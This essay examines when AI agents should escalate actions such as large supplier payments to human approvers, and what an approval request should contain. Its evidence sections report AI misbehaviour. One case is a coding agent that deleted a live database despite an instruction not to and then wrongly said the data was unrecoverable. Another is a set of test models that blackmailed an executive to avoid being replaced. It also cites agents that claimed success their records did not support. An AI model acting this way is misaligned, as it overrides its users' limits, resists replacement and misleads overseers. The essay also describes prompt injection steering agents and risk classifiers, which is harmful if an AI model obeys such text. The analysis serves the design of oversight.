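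People can check the reviewer by reading some of the actions it approved, but a small random sample usually misses a rare fault. If one approved action in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 50 has about a 5 per cent chance of including one. A 95 per cent chance requires a sample of about 3,000, which would take 150 hours to read at three minutes each. Planting requests the reviewer should block takes less work, because the company already knows the right answers.

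For high-impact actions, a company can also let the automated reviewer block an action but not approve it. The reviewer could stop the 480,000-euro payment immediately if it noticed a problem, but the payment would go through only if the treasurer approved it. She would have time to check it because the reviewer could settle the routine requests that would otherwise fill her day.

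## Which actions an agent should escalate

A company that wants its treasurer to spend her time on the payments that matter needs a rule for choosing them. Each request for her approval costs money and causes delay, and she will sometimes refuse a good payment by mistake. Asking her makes sense only if the losses she is likely to prevent outweigh the expense, the delay and the mistaken refusals.

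### What asking is worth

Suppose a payment is bad with probability *p*. A bad payment loses the company *L*, and a good one brings it a benefit *B*. If the agent pays without asking, the company can expect

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

If the agent asks, the treasurer rejects a bad payment with probability *c*, her catch rate, and wrongly refuses a good one with probability *r*. The review and the delay cost *k*. The company can then expect

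(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*B* − *p*(1 − *c*)*L* − *k*

The difference between the two is the value of asking:

*pcL* − (1 − *p*)*rB* − *k*

As an illustration, suppose the 480,000-euro payment has a 1 per cent chance of being fraudulent, paying the supplier on time is worth 2,000 euros, the treasurer wrongly refuses 5 per cent of legitimate payments, and a review costs 40 euros. If she catches a fraction *c* of fraudulent payments, her review prevents an expected loss of 4,800*c* euros. Wrongful refusals cost 99 euros on average, so asking her is worth 4,800*c* − 139 euros after the cost of the review. This is positive if she catches more than about 3 per cent of fraudulent payments. Anthropic's paid testers caught only 13.6 per cent of planted dangerous commands, but that is still above this threshold.

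A payment of 2,000 euros never justifies the same review. At a 1 per cent chance of fraud, the expected loss is 20 euros, so even a perfect reviewer would save only half of what the review costs. We can find the limit between these two amounts by assuming the benefit of paying on time is always the same share of the payment.

| Catch rate | Smallest payment worth a 40-euro review |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 4,100 euros |
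| 50% | about 8,300 euros |
| 10% | about 50,400 euros |
| 5% | about 136,000 euros |

Worse reviewers should receive fewer requests, because their reviews cost as much and prevent less harm. The limit also has to apply to the total an agent pays one recipient over some period. Otherwise a thief who knew that the limit was 4,100 euros could ask the agent for 120 payments of 4,000 euros.

The chance of fraud matters as much as the amount. If that chance were 0.1 per cent, the treasurer would have to catch 29 per cent of fraudulent payments for the review to be worthwhile. If the supplier had used the same account for ten years and the chance were one in 100,000, the expected loss would be under five euros and any review would cost more than it saved. The large payment deserves attention mainly because the supplier's bank details changed yesterday.

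In the formula, a loss of 480,000 euros counts as 240 times as bad as a loss of 2,000 euros. A small company that would go bankrupt from the larger loss should give it more weight than that. To use the formula for harm to patients, managers would have to put a price on an injury, and they may prefer to require a person's decision instead.

### Paying, asking or refusing

The 3 per cent figure is based on an agent that would otherwise pay, but an agent could also refuse. With the same inputs, paying without asking loses the company 2,820 euros on average, so an agent that can't reach anyone should withhold the payment.

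Compared with refusing, asking is worth 4,800*c* − 2,959 euros, which is positive only if the treasurer catches more than about 62 per cent of bad payments. If she catches 30 per cent, asking her is much better than paying automatically but worse than refusing all such payments. This assumes that a refusal costs the company only the 2,000-euro benefit. In practice the company still owes the supplier, so refusing has to mean something like holding the payment until the supplier confirms its account in person.

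A company should decide what the agent does by default before calculating whether a review is worthwhile, because the answer depends on that default. Having a mediocre reviewer check a suspicious payment can be better than paying it automatically but worse than holding it.

### Why an agent that is unsure gains by waiting

The company makes this calculation from outside the agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether an agent would itself have a reason to let a person stop it. In the paper's model, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either let it continue or switch it off. The robot is designed to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is because she can't write down all her preferences.

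Let *U* be the value of the action to her, and count switching off as 0. If she is rational, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is the smaller of these two amounts:

- E[*U* | *U* > 0] × Pr(*U* > 0), the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good
- E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × Pr(*U* < 0), the expected loss from the cases where it is bad

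Neither amount can be negative, so waiting never makes the robot worse off. If it thinks both kinds of case are possible, waiting is strictly better. For the 480,000-euro payment, the amounts are 1,980 and 4,800 euros, so an agent with these beliefs would gain 1,980 euros by waiting for a perfect treasurer. It has a reason to wait even without a built-in respect for authority, because it can learn something from her answer about what it is trying to achieve.

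Human error weakens this argument. Suppose the treasurer wrongly refuses 5 per cent of good payments and reviewing costs nothing. Waiting for her is worth 441 euros if she catches 70 per cent of bad payments, but −519 euros if she catches half. In the second case, the agent does better by refusing the payment itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, since the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

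They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from waiting is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, and *C* is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The robot gains more from waiting if it is very unsure and she can tell good actions from bad ones, but it loses if she overrides it at random. For example, if an action has an expected gain of 1,000 euros and she stops it 5 per cent of the time for reasons unrelated to its value, waiting costs the robot 50 euros on average.

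An agent has less reason to wait for its user as it grows more certain of her wishes or gathers evidence that she makes careless decisions. A developer could make the agent less certain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance between an agent too certain to defer and one too uncertain to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) changes the game's structure to allow for people with limited rationality.

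The model also assumes that the agent wants what is best for the person, which Pistillo and colleagues doubt that developers can guarantee. It further assumes that the person is the agent's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with other sources might have reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. The off-switch game is a good argument for building agents that treat a refusal as information, but it gives a company no reason to let the agent alone choose when to ask.

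### Waiting, buying time and asking someone else

The treasurer may take hours to answer. At 10 per cent annual interest, a one-day delay on 480,000 euros costs about 130 euros, which raises the break-even catch rate from about 3 per cent to 6 per cent. Other decisions are far more urgent, and an early trial of office assistants showed that an agent can handle an unanswered question very badly.

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe software agents that helped a research group at the University of Southern California. Each user had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. An early version learned from users' past answers when to ask them. If a user didn't reply, Friday waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then let it act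 by itself after five minutes, with these results:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from earlier examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

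Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent needs more than a single choice between asking and acting. They replaced it with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence in which the agent can ask someone, wait, buy time, ask someone else or decide for itself. For example, Friday could ask its user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, ask again and then decide. In its simplest form, the expected value of a strategy is

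∫ *P*(*t*) [*Q*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t*

where *P*(*t*) is the probability density of getting a decision at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the expected quality of that decision and *W*(*t*) is the cost of having waited until then. The agent should take a decision back once the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the quality it would lose by deciding alone. Buying time helps most when the person is moderately likely to respond. A person who is about to answer doesn't need the extra time, and one who is unreachable won't use it.

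The best strategy changed with the user's location, because replies took about five minutes from an office computer and an hour from a handheld device. For a small meeting with the user in her office, asking her before acting had an expected value of 41.9, compared with 14.8 for acting without asking. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, both strategies had an expected value of 14.6.

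The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings for about ten users between June and December 2000. After the researchers introduced these strategies, none of the four failures recurred, and the remaining mistakes were mostly questions asked a few minutes too early. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the developers were among the users and meetings are much less risky than payments.

The same reasoning leads to opposite conclusions for the payment and for an infected server. The payments agent could ask the treasurer, ask the supplier for another day, contact the finance director and then leave the payment unsent.

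For the server, suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure of an infection that costs 2,000 euros a minute, while disconnecting a healthy server costs 30,000 euros. With a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, disconnecting immediately has an expected cost of 3,000 euros, and each minute of waiting has an expected cost of 1,800 euros. Unless someone can answer within about 100 seconds, the agent should disconnect the server first and then ask whether to reconnect it. If the agent has the option of blocking just the server's outside connections, it can give someone more time to answer at a lower cost.

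Mirsky and colleagues propose using transfer-of-control strategies for current agents. They add that transfer-of-control models must allow for uncertainty about what a tool will do, whether anyone can reverse its effects, and what permissions the agent has.

### Many agents and one person

The value-of-asking formula also leaves out the effect of each request on the treasurer's other reviews. Suppose she is reviewing eight payments of 480,000 euros, each with a 1 per cent chance of fraud, and catches 70 per cent of fraudulent ones. A ninth request, for 20,000 euros, distracts her and lowers her catch rate to 65 per cent. Reviewing the small payment gains about 86 euros but adds 1,920 euros to the expected losses on the other eight. A limit that makes sense for one agent can therefore be too low when 50 agents send requests to the same treasurer.

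Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, studied agents that each lack a piece of information and share one person who can supply it. Each agent can search the records, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. They proved that scoring each agent's question separately can't always give the best order, because the best question to answer first depends on all the others. An agent with other work may also gain by asking earlier, since it can keep working until the answer arrives.

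If an agent searches for information before asking a person, it may spare them an interruption, but each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the company's records contain a delivery date the agent needs, and that each search has a 50 per cent chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding, but after three failures the next has only a 17 per cent chance. The agent can also ask while it keeps searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

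In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cost 18 to 31 per cent less on average than three common rules for when to ask a person. The simulations covered only requests for missing information and assumed that the person always answers correctly. Someone reviewing a payment may be wrong, but requests still compete for her limited time.

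### Impact, permission or confidence

A company has to turn these calculations into a trigger that software can apply. The trigger can depend on the action's possible impact, the agent's permission to take it, or the agent's stated confidence.

| Trigger | Example for the payments agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Escalate payments above 8,300 euros to changed bank details | Misses harm that nobody thought to classify |
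| Permission | Escalate payments to accounts that nobody has approved | Permits a bad payment to an approved account |
| Stated confidence | Escalate when the agent is less than 99 per cent sure | Fails when the agent is confident and wrong |

Escalating when confidence is low seems appealing because the decision adapts to each case. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the best threshold for an agent that estimates its own accuracy perfectly. In the notation above, the agent should escalate when its probability of being right is below 1 − *k*/*L*. This is the value-of-asking formula for a reviewer who never makes a mistake.

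If a review costs 40 euros, the agent should be at least 98 per cent sure before making the 2,000-euro payment without one, and at least 99.992 per cent sure before making the 480,000-euro payment. An agent that is 99 per cent sure should therefore make the small payment and escalate the large one. But it would escalate the large payment if it were 99.99 per cent sure and not if it were 99.999 per cent sure, and estimates that precise are hard to check. A company would need about 36,000 comparable payments without an error to be reasonably sure that the agent's error rate was below one in 12,000, the maximum that the higher threshold allows.

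*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) develops a more elaborate confidence trigger. The agent updates its estimate of its chance of success as it works, and passes the task to a stronger model when that seems worthwhile. How well this works still depends on how accurate that estimate is.

Permission triggers avoid this problem when software outside the agent enforces them. In the office trial, users could forbid Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime or require it to ask them in certain situations. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agent check its own action against rules for the organisation, the workflow, the agent and the situation, then go ahead, correct itself or escalate. This can help the agent interpret rules written in ordinary language, but the paper acknowledges that the same check can give different answers on different runs and that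 malicious text can manipulate it. For large payments, a fixed check outside the agent is safer.

For high-impact actions, the decision to escalate should depend first on impact and permission. The agent's stated confidence is a useful addition, because the agent may notice something odd about a payment that no rule covers. As in Sato's draft, stated confidence should be able to add an escalation but not cancel one.

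### Whether agents ask when they should

Recent tests give good reason not to rely on an agent's own judgment. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should act in one version of each pair, but one changed detail in the other means it should refuse or ask for clarification. A pair counted only if the model handled both versions correctly, so always acting or always stopping would score zero, and choosing at random would score at most 25 per cent. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 per cent, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50 per cent.

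The models also sometimes recognised the problem too late. When asked to cancel a flight and book a seat on the next one, agents cancelled the original booking before discovering that no suitable seat was available. They reported the problem, but by then the simulated traveller had no flight. Liu and colleagues found that knowing when to stop was largely independent of skill at completing tasks, so a company can't assume that a more capable agent will also be better at stopping to ask.

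*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice missing information. It removes or obscures several necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gives agents a tool for asking about them. With all the information, the four models tested solved 86 to 91 per cent of the database tasks. When the models had to decide what to ask, the best solved less than 40 per cent of the database tasks, and none solved more than about 12 per cent of the programming tasks.

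Some models hardly asked about missing facts. GPT-5.3-Codex resolved only 14 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 per cent. Claude's figure fell to 11 per cent when it had only the task description and couldn't inspect the database. Many gaps become visible only after work starts, so an agent allowed to ask only while planning would miss them. Training helped a smaller model ask better questions, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work. But in these tests another language model stood in for the person, and the questions were about missing facts, not approval of risky actions.

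DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions, such as loan approvals and content moderation. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The accuracy at which models became more likely to act than to escalate differed widely, even between models from the same developer. It was about 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and about 91 per cent for GPT-5-nano. Models overestimated their accuracy in 66 per cent of the combinations of model and condition.

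Telling a small Qwen model that a mistake was four times as bad as an escalation barely improved its decisions. It made the better choice by that measure 62 per cent of the time before it was told and 64 per cent after, rising to 79 per cent when it also reasoned at length before choosing. Further training raised this to 100 per cent, but only when the model was given an accuracy figure. Without one, it generated its own and its score fell to about 84 per cent. A payments agent rarely receives a reliable figure for the chance that a particular supplier's new account is genuine.

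These tests used models available by spring 2026, so newer ones may do better. Agents have also taken destructive actions without permission outside tests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his account, he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. It wrote that he couldn't restore the data, although he later did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This separation would prevent such a deletion even if an agent didn't follow an instruction like Lemkin's.

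An agent may also behave better if it can escalate a problem to someone. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, models generally preferred ethical ways to achieve their goals but were willing to cause harm when the tests blocked those. In one scenario, models acting as a company's email agent learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair, and some tried to blackmail him.

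In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, Francesca Gomez (2025) repeated this scenario with ten models and gave them an escalation channel that, when used, guaranteed a pause and an independent review. The average blackmail rate fell from 38.7 to 1.2 per cent, and to 0.85 per cent when the agents also received a bulletin about compliance.

That is a large effect for a measure that is easy to implement. However, the channel gave the agent a way to delay its own replacement, which an agent about to pay an invoice doesn't need. The experiment supports giving agents a channel that leads to a real review, but it doesn't test whether they would recognise an ordinary payment that someone ought to check.

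### Evidence that would settle the thresholds

To replace the illustrative inputs, a company would need to know how often each kind of action is bad, what the bad ones cost, and how well its reviewers perform at different workloads. Ordinary approval records can't provide this, because they don't show what happened to bad payments that nobody escalated.

A randomised trial could measure how many fraudulent payments the treasurer catches. With the inputs used here, payments below about 4,100 euros never justify a review, and those above 50,400 euros justify one even if she catches only a tenth of the fraudulent ones. It is uncertain whether payments between these amounts justify a review, so the company could send a random half of them to the treasurer and let the agent handle the rest as it does now. Investigators would later check every payment with its supplier, including the ones she refused.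 If 1 per cent were fraudulent, 10,000 payments would include about 100 fraudulent ones, half of them in the treasurer's group. That would be enough to measure her catch rate to within about 14 percentage points and distinguish a good reviewer from a poor one. Few companies make that many comparable payments to changed bank details, so several would probably have to combine their results.

The company could compare triggers less expensively by having software record which payments each one would have escalated, without sending them to anyone, and having investigators check a random sample of all payments. If the agent's stated confidence identified bad payments that the impact and permission rules missed, it would be worth using as a trigger too. The company would need a separate trial to measure how the treasurer's catch rate changes with the number of requests she receives each day.

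## What the person deciding needs to know

Sending the right payments to the treasurer for review helps only if she can tell which ones to approve. The agent may have read a hundred documents about the supplier, while she has 15 minutes and only the information in the request. According to *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, review becomes a formality when reviewers see the proposed action without the reasoning, the data behind it or the possible consequences.

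### The questions a request has to answer

The treasurer needs to know exactly what will happen if she approves a payment, including the amount, the recipient, the account number and when the money will leave. "Settle the supplier's invoice" isn't enough, because it could describe a payment to either the old account or the new one. She should also know what the agent has already done. If it has put the new account number in the supplier's file, refusing this payment won't remove it, and the agent may use it for next month's invoice.

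She also needs to know why the agent is asking now. If it asks at 13:50 for an answer by 14:00, the invoice may have just arrived or may have sat in a queue for a week. She can tell which if the request includes the invoice's arrival and due dates.

A treasurer asked to approve a payment needs to know why the software escalated it, because the reason determines what to check. If the software escalated the payment because of its size, she should compare the invoice with the order and the delivery. If the reason was a new account, someone has to phone the supplier to confirm the account is theirs. A treasurer who sees only "approval required" might check the delivery carefully and still approve a payment to a thief's account.

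An agent that proposes a payment has usually found reasons to make it, so a request that gives only those reasons will nearly always look convincing. The request therefore needs a separate section for anything that counts against the payment. If the agent found nothing, it should list what it checked, because "no problems found" could mean that it compared the payment with 31 earlier invoices or with none.

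Unknown facts also need their own place. Suppose someone has phoned the supplier and got no answer. An unanswered call is about as likely when the change of bank is genuine as when it is false, so it isn't evidence of fraud. But the treasurer learns from it that nobody has completed the most useful check.

Her decision also depends on what else the company could do, such as hold the payment for a day or pay into the old account. If the change was false, the old account is the right one, and if the supplier has closed it, the bank will probably return the money. A request that offers only "approve" and "reject" leaves out both options.

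She should also see whether anyone can undo the payment, and what will happen if she answers late or not at all. In an example from *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a customer with two orders mentions cancelling only one. The agent asks a person about it, giving a set of answers and a default that applies if nobody answers in time. Someone who can't see that default may assume that ignoring the question changes nothing.

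### Two published lists

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, lists five things that an agent should hand over when it escalates:

- the original task, word for word
- what it has done, what it tried without success and where things stand
- why it escalated, with the evidence for that
- the saved state it needs to resume without starting again
- its suggestion for what the person should do, labelled as a suggestion

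Bandara and colleagues give a shorter list in PAGRL, their scheme for having an agent check its own actions against an organisation's rules. An escalation message contains the intended action, the rules that triggered the escalation, and the agent's reasoning about whether those rules permit the action.

| Question | Roitman | Bandara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly will happen? | Only the task and its current state | Yes |
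| Why now? | No | No |
| Why did the agent escalate? | Yes | Yes |
| What supports the action, and what contradicts it? | Partly, through failed attempts and the evidence for escalating | Only the agent's reasoning about the rules |
| What is unknown? | If uncertainty caused the escalation | If uncertainty caused the escalation |
| What else could the organisation do? | The agent's suggestion | No |
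| Can anyone undo it? | No | If irreversibility triggered a rule |
| What will delay or silence cause? | No | No |

The lists differ partly because Roitman mainly considers an agent that is stuck and needs help to continue, while Bandara and colleagues' agent is ready to act and needs permission. Even if the company combined the two lists, the treasurer would not learn what a day's delay costs or what happens if she doesn't reply.

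In one of Bandara and colleagues' examples, a supermarket chain's purchasing agent proposes a $45,000 order to a verified supplier. The agent escalates the order because irreversible actions need a person's confirmation and orders above $10,000 need approval, and a manager approves it. The three required parts of the message would show that the order is large and irreversible, which is fairly obvious from the order itself. They wouldn't include how much stock the shops have left or how reliable the sales forecast is.

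Roitman's medical example is closer to what a decision-maker needs. When a safety checker is less than 70 per cent confident in a recommendation about a patient's glucose levels, it passes on the recommendation, the specific safety concern, its confidence score and a more cautious alternative. This information goes first to another agent, though, which decides whether to involve a clinician.

An agent given a good list may also fill it in badly. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks that they couldn't finish without outside help, for example because they lacked permission to change the faulty files. The agents could escalate by filing a ticket. A language model rated 3,149 of these tickets and judged that 74.1 per cent contained enough for the recipient to act immediately. Nearly all described the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7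 per cent left out some of what the agent had already done or checked. A payments agent with the same habit might ask clearly for approval but not mention that it had already changed the supplier's file.

The rating model was given only the task and the ticket, so it could judge whether a ticket seemed complete but not whether it was true. It was also one of the eight models that wrote the tickets. It rated 92.1 per cent of its own tickets sufficient, the highest share for any of the eight, although it wasn't told which model had written each ticket.

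### One payment, two requests

Suppose the treasurer receives this request:

> Invoice 7731 from Brandt Pumps is ready for your approval.

The person deciding doesn't know that the 480,000 euros would go to a new account, so she can't judge whether to send it. She can decide whether to trust the agent, or she can ask for the file. With 40 requests waiting, she will probably approve this one.

The company could send her this instead:

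> Should we pay Brandt Pumps 480,000 euros today for invoice 7731? The payment is due today and is on hold because the bank account is new. A clerk changed the account in the supplier's file yesterday after an email from the supplier's usual address. The money would go to an account ending 9026, but we made all 31 earlier payments to an account ending 4471. The pumps have arrived and the invoice matches the order. However, the email came one day before our largest payment to this supplier. We don't know whether the supplier really changed banks. A colleague called the number in the original contract at 9:40 today and got no answer. If the account is false, we will probably not get the money back. Waiting until tomorrow costs about 130 euros in interest. You can pay now, hold the payment until someone reaches the supplier, pay the old account, or refuse. If you do not answer by 15:00, the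 request goes to the finance director. If neither of you answers, the payment stays on hold. I have linked the invoice, email, record of the change, original contract and call log.

The treasurer can now decide to wait, and she can see why that makes sense. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the account is false, paying now has an expected loss of 4,800 euros. Suppose another call tomorrow has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the supplier, which would settle the matter. Waiting a day then avoids 3,840 euros of that expected loss and costs about 130 euros. Waiting would still be worthwhile if only one such account change in 2,900 were false. She doesn't have to do this calculation, because the request gives the two amounts that matter most, 480,000 and 130 euros.

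The second request takes a minute or two to read. AWS recommends storing the full record before notifying the reviewer, making it available where she approves or refuses the request, and highlighting the main factors. That seems right for a payment, since nobody can check 40 requests a day if each contains everything the agent has read.

### When the agent under review writes the account

The second request is useful only if it is accurate. If the payments agent writes it, the agent may misread the email or leave out the failed call. If an attacker has planted instructions in a document, the agent might report a successful call that nobody made. Chen and colleagues found that coding agents sometimes claimed success when the record of their work didn't support it. The treasurer therefore needs some evidence that hasn't passed through the agent.

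Links to original records let her compare the agent's summary with the email, the contract and the history of the supplier's file. But if the agent chooses the links, it can leave out the record that matters. People also often don't open links. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which participants opened at least one of an AI system's sources only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. The request itself should therefore show the old and new account numbers, copied by fixed software directly from the payment instruction and the supplier's file.

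A system separate from the working agent can also gather other evidence. In *Agentic Metacognition* (2025), a second agent monitors the first and writes the handover, including the original request, partial results and an account of what went wrong. Chen and colleagues used simpler software that monitored for errors and filled in part of the ticket with the errors and attempted commands it detected. Either method makes it harder for the working agent to leave out a failed attempt. Roitman likewise recommends having one agent produce the work and another check it, and checking with a fixed test instead of a language model wherever possible.

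However, a second agent that reads the same forged email may believe it too. AWS similarly warns that a language model classifying an action's risk could be manipulated into calling it low-risk if the model is exposed to the same untrusted content as the request. AWS therefore wants fixed rules to make the final decision on risk. For the payment, fixed software can reliably report that the account number changed yesterday and who changed it, but not whether the supplier wanted the change.

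Only a source outside the company's records can confirm whether they are correct, so it is worth calling the supplier directly on its old number. A call takes longer than opening a link and may need several attempts, but it can reveal that every record in the company's system is wrong.

Some invented figures show how much a call can add. Suppose that before anyone calls, there is a 1 per cent chance that the new account is false. An email with the right invoice number barely changes this, because a thief who had broken into the supplier's mailbox could send the same email. Now suppose that when someone phones, the person who answers confirms 99 per cent of genuine changes and 2 per cent of false ones, since a thief occasionally controls the phone line as well. After a confirmation, the chance of fraud is

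(0.01 × 0.02) / (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0002

The chance of fraud is then about one in 4,900, and the expected loss falls from 4,800 euros to about 98. If the person denies the change, the chance of fraud rises to about 50 per cent. It stays that low because false changes are rare and some employees deny genuine changes they haven't heard about. A 50 per cent chance of losing 480,000 euros is still ample reason to hold the payment.

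### Structured handovers between doctors

Hospitals have more experience with this problem, because doctors finishing a shift have to tell the next ones what they need to know about each patient. Starmer, Spector and colleagues studied a structured handover called I-PASS in nine hospitals (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the doctor taking over repeats the main points.

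The researchers recorded errors at each hospital for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and then recorded errors again during the same months of the year as the first period. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100 admissions. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the improvement came from having healthier patients in the second period. Doctors passed on more of the important information, and spoken handovers took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4).

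These are large improvements, and errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. But the study had no randomly chosen comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals may explain part of the improvement. The doctors also had a workshop, practice sessions and feedback from senior colleagues, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the list alone.

A later programme for orthopaedic patients had less clear results. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* compares 1,012 patients admitted before the programme with 972 admitted after it. It reports no significant difference in readmissions, blood clots, delirium or the infections it tracked, although 70 per cent of the staff who answered a survey thought communication and patient safety had improved. Many things besides handovers affect those outcomes,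 so the programme may still have prevented smaller errors. But if a company's approvers like a new request form, that doesn't prove they decide better.

The comparison with AI agents is also loose. A doctor at the end of a shift isn't trying to get a proposal approved, and the next doctor takes over a patient's care for hours instead of making one decision. I-PASS gives some support for a fixed structure and for having the recipient repeat the main points, but no evidence that a good form would expose a false bank account.

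Agent software has been slower to adopt the repetition than the structure. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes three commercial products, from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce, that transfer a customer's conversation from an AI agent to an employee. They pass on the history or a summary, but none of the examples tests whether the employee has understood it. A payment system could include a simple test by asking the treasurer, before she approves, whether the supplier has confirmed the account. If she answers yes, the software could show her the call log and ask again.

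### Explanations and confidence scores

The evidence so far doesn't show that a longer explanation of an agent's proposal helps the person deciding. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, which *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes, longer explanations made participants more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which participants first decided alone, then saw an AI system's prediction, and then saw an explanation of it. Their average confidence was 3.66 alone, 3.61 with the prediction and 3.81 with the explanation. Their accuracy with the explanation was 48.8 per cent, no better than with the prediction alone. For the treasurer, such an explanation could be worse than none, because someone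 who feels surer is less likely to make the phone call.

Warren and colleagues tested explanations by asking 208 people recruited online to judge eight factual claims each. An AI system gave a verdict and a certainty score, and some participants also saw an explanation of either the verdict or the system's uncertainty. Everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict. Participants then chose between using the system's verdict and doing more research, a choice similar to the treasurer's between paying and waiting.

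Participants overwhelmingly rated the documents as the most useful information, whether the system was right or wrong. But those who saw an explanation used the documents less. People tended to rely on the system's explanations if they trusted it more, and on the documents if they trusted it less. A persuasive explanation could therefore lead the treasurer to use the records less when she most needs them.

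*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, contains further results from what appears to be the same experiment. The type of explanation made no significant difference to people's confidence in their own decisions. On a scale from 1 to 7, average confidence was between 5.80 and 5.86 when the system's advice was correct, and between 5.59 and 5.76 when it was wrong. Because confidence was only slightly lower when the advice was wrong, feeling unsure would not be a reliable warning to a treasurer that the advice is bad.

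Some explanations seem to help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI systems and found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12 per cent. It also cites earlier work in which explanations improved people's decisions by showing where the AI might fail. By that standard, an agent asking someone to approve a payment gives a better explanation by saying "this account is new and nobody has confirmed it" than by writing a paragraph about how well the payment fits company policy.

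The evidence on confidence scores is mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment in which showing a model's confidence helped people adjust how much they trusted it, and *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a medical study in which confidence scores improved the accuracy of diagnoses. But in that paper's own data, a system's confidence did not strongly predict whether people changed their answers, which fits Zheng and colleagues' doubts about relying on such scores.

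A score also helps only if it is accurate, which is hard to check when fraud is rare. The company could instead give the treasurer a count from its own records, such as how many of the last 200 changes of bank details turned out to be fraudulent. The agent's explanation should be short, cite the records it relies on and come after the evidence. Some designs hide the agent's recommendation until the person has made a first judgment.

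### Testing whether a request is sufficient

A request is sufficient if people who read it decide about as well as people who have the whole file and enough time to investigate. Chen and colleagues rated how complete requests were, which doesn't test this. They also found that when their software reminded an agent of the errors it had met and offered a partly completed ticket, the share of blocked repairs that the agent eventually finished rose from 7.6 to 21.8 per cent. But a script removed the obstacle whenever the agent escalated correctly, so no person had to understand a ticket.

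A better experiment would use payments that investigators have already found to be good or bad. Researchers would randomly divide finance staff into three groups. One would see the one-line request, another would see the full request, and the third would see the whole file and could phone the supplier. The researchers would compare how many bad payments each group approved, how many good ones it refused and how long it took.

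They should decide beforehand how close the results have to be. They might call the full request sufficient if the people who read it catch at most 10 percentage points fewer bad payments than the people with the whole file, without refusing many more good ones. If both groups really catch 70 per cent, each group would have to judge about 260 bad payments for an 80 per cent chance of showing this. If each person judges ten requests, two of them bad, that means 130 people in each group, and somewhat more because one person's answers tend to be alike.

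Some requests should contain a planted error, such as a report of a phone call that never happened. If people catch far fewer bad payments when the agent's account is wrong, the request relies too much on the agent, and the company should add evidence from other sources. Researchers could also give people two versions of a case that differ in one important fact, such as whether the supplier has confirmed the account. If people make the same decision in both, they either haven't noticed the fact or haven't understood why it matters.

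## How often people reject bad proposals

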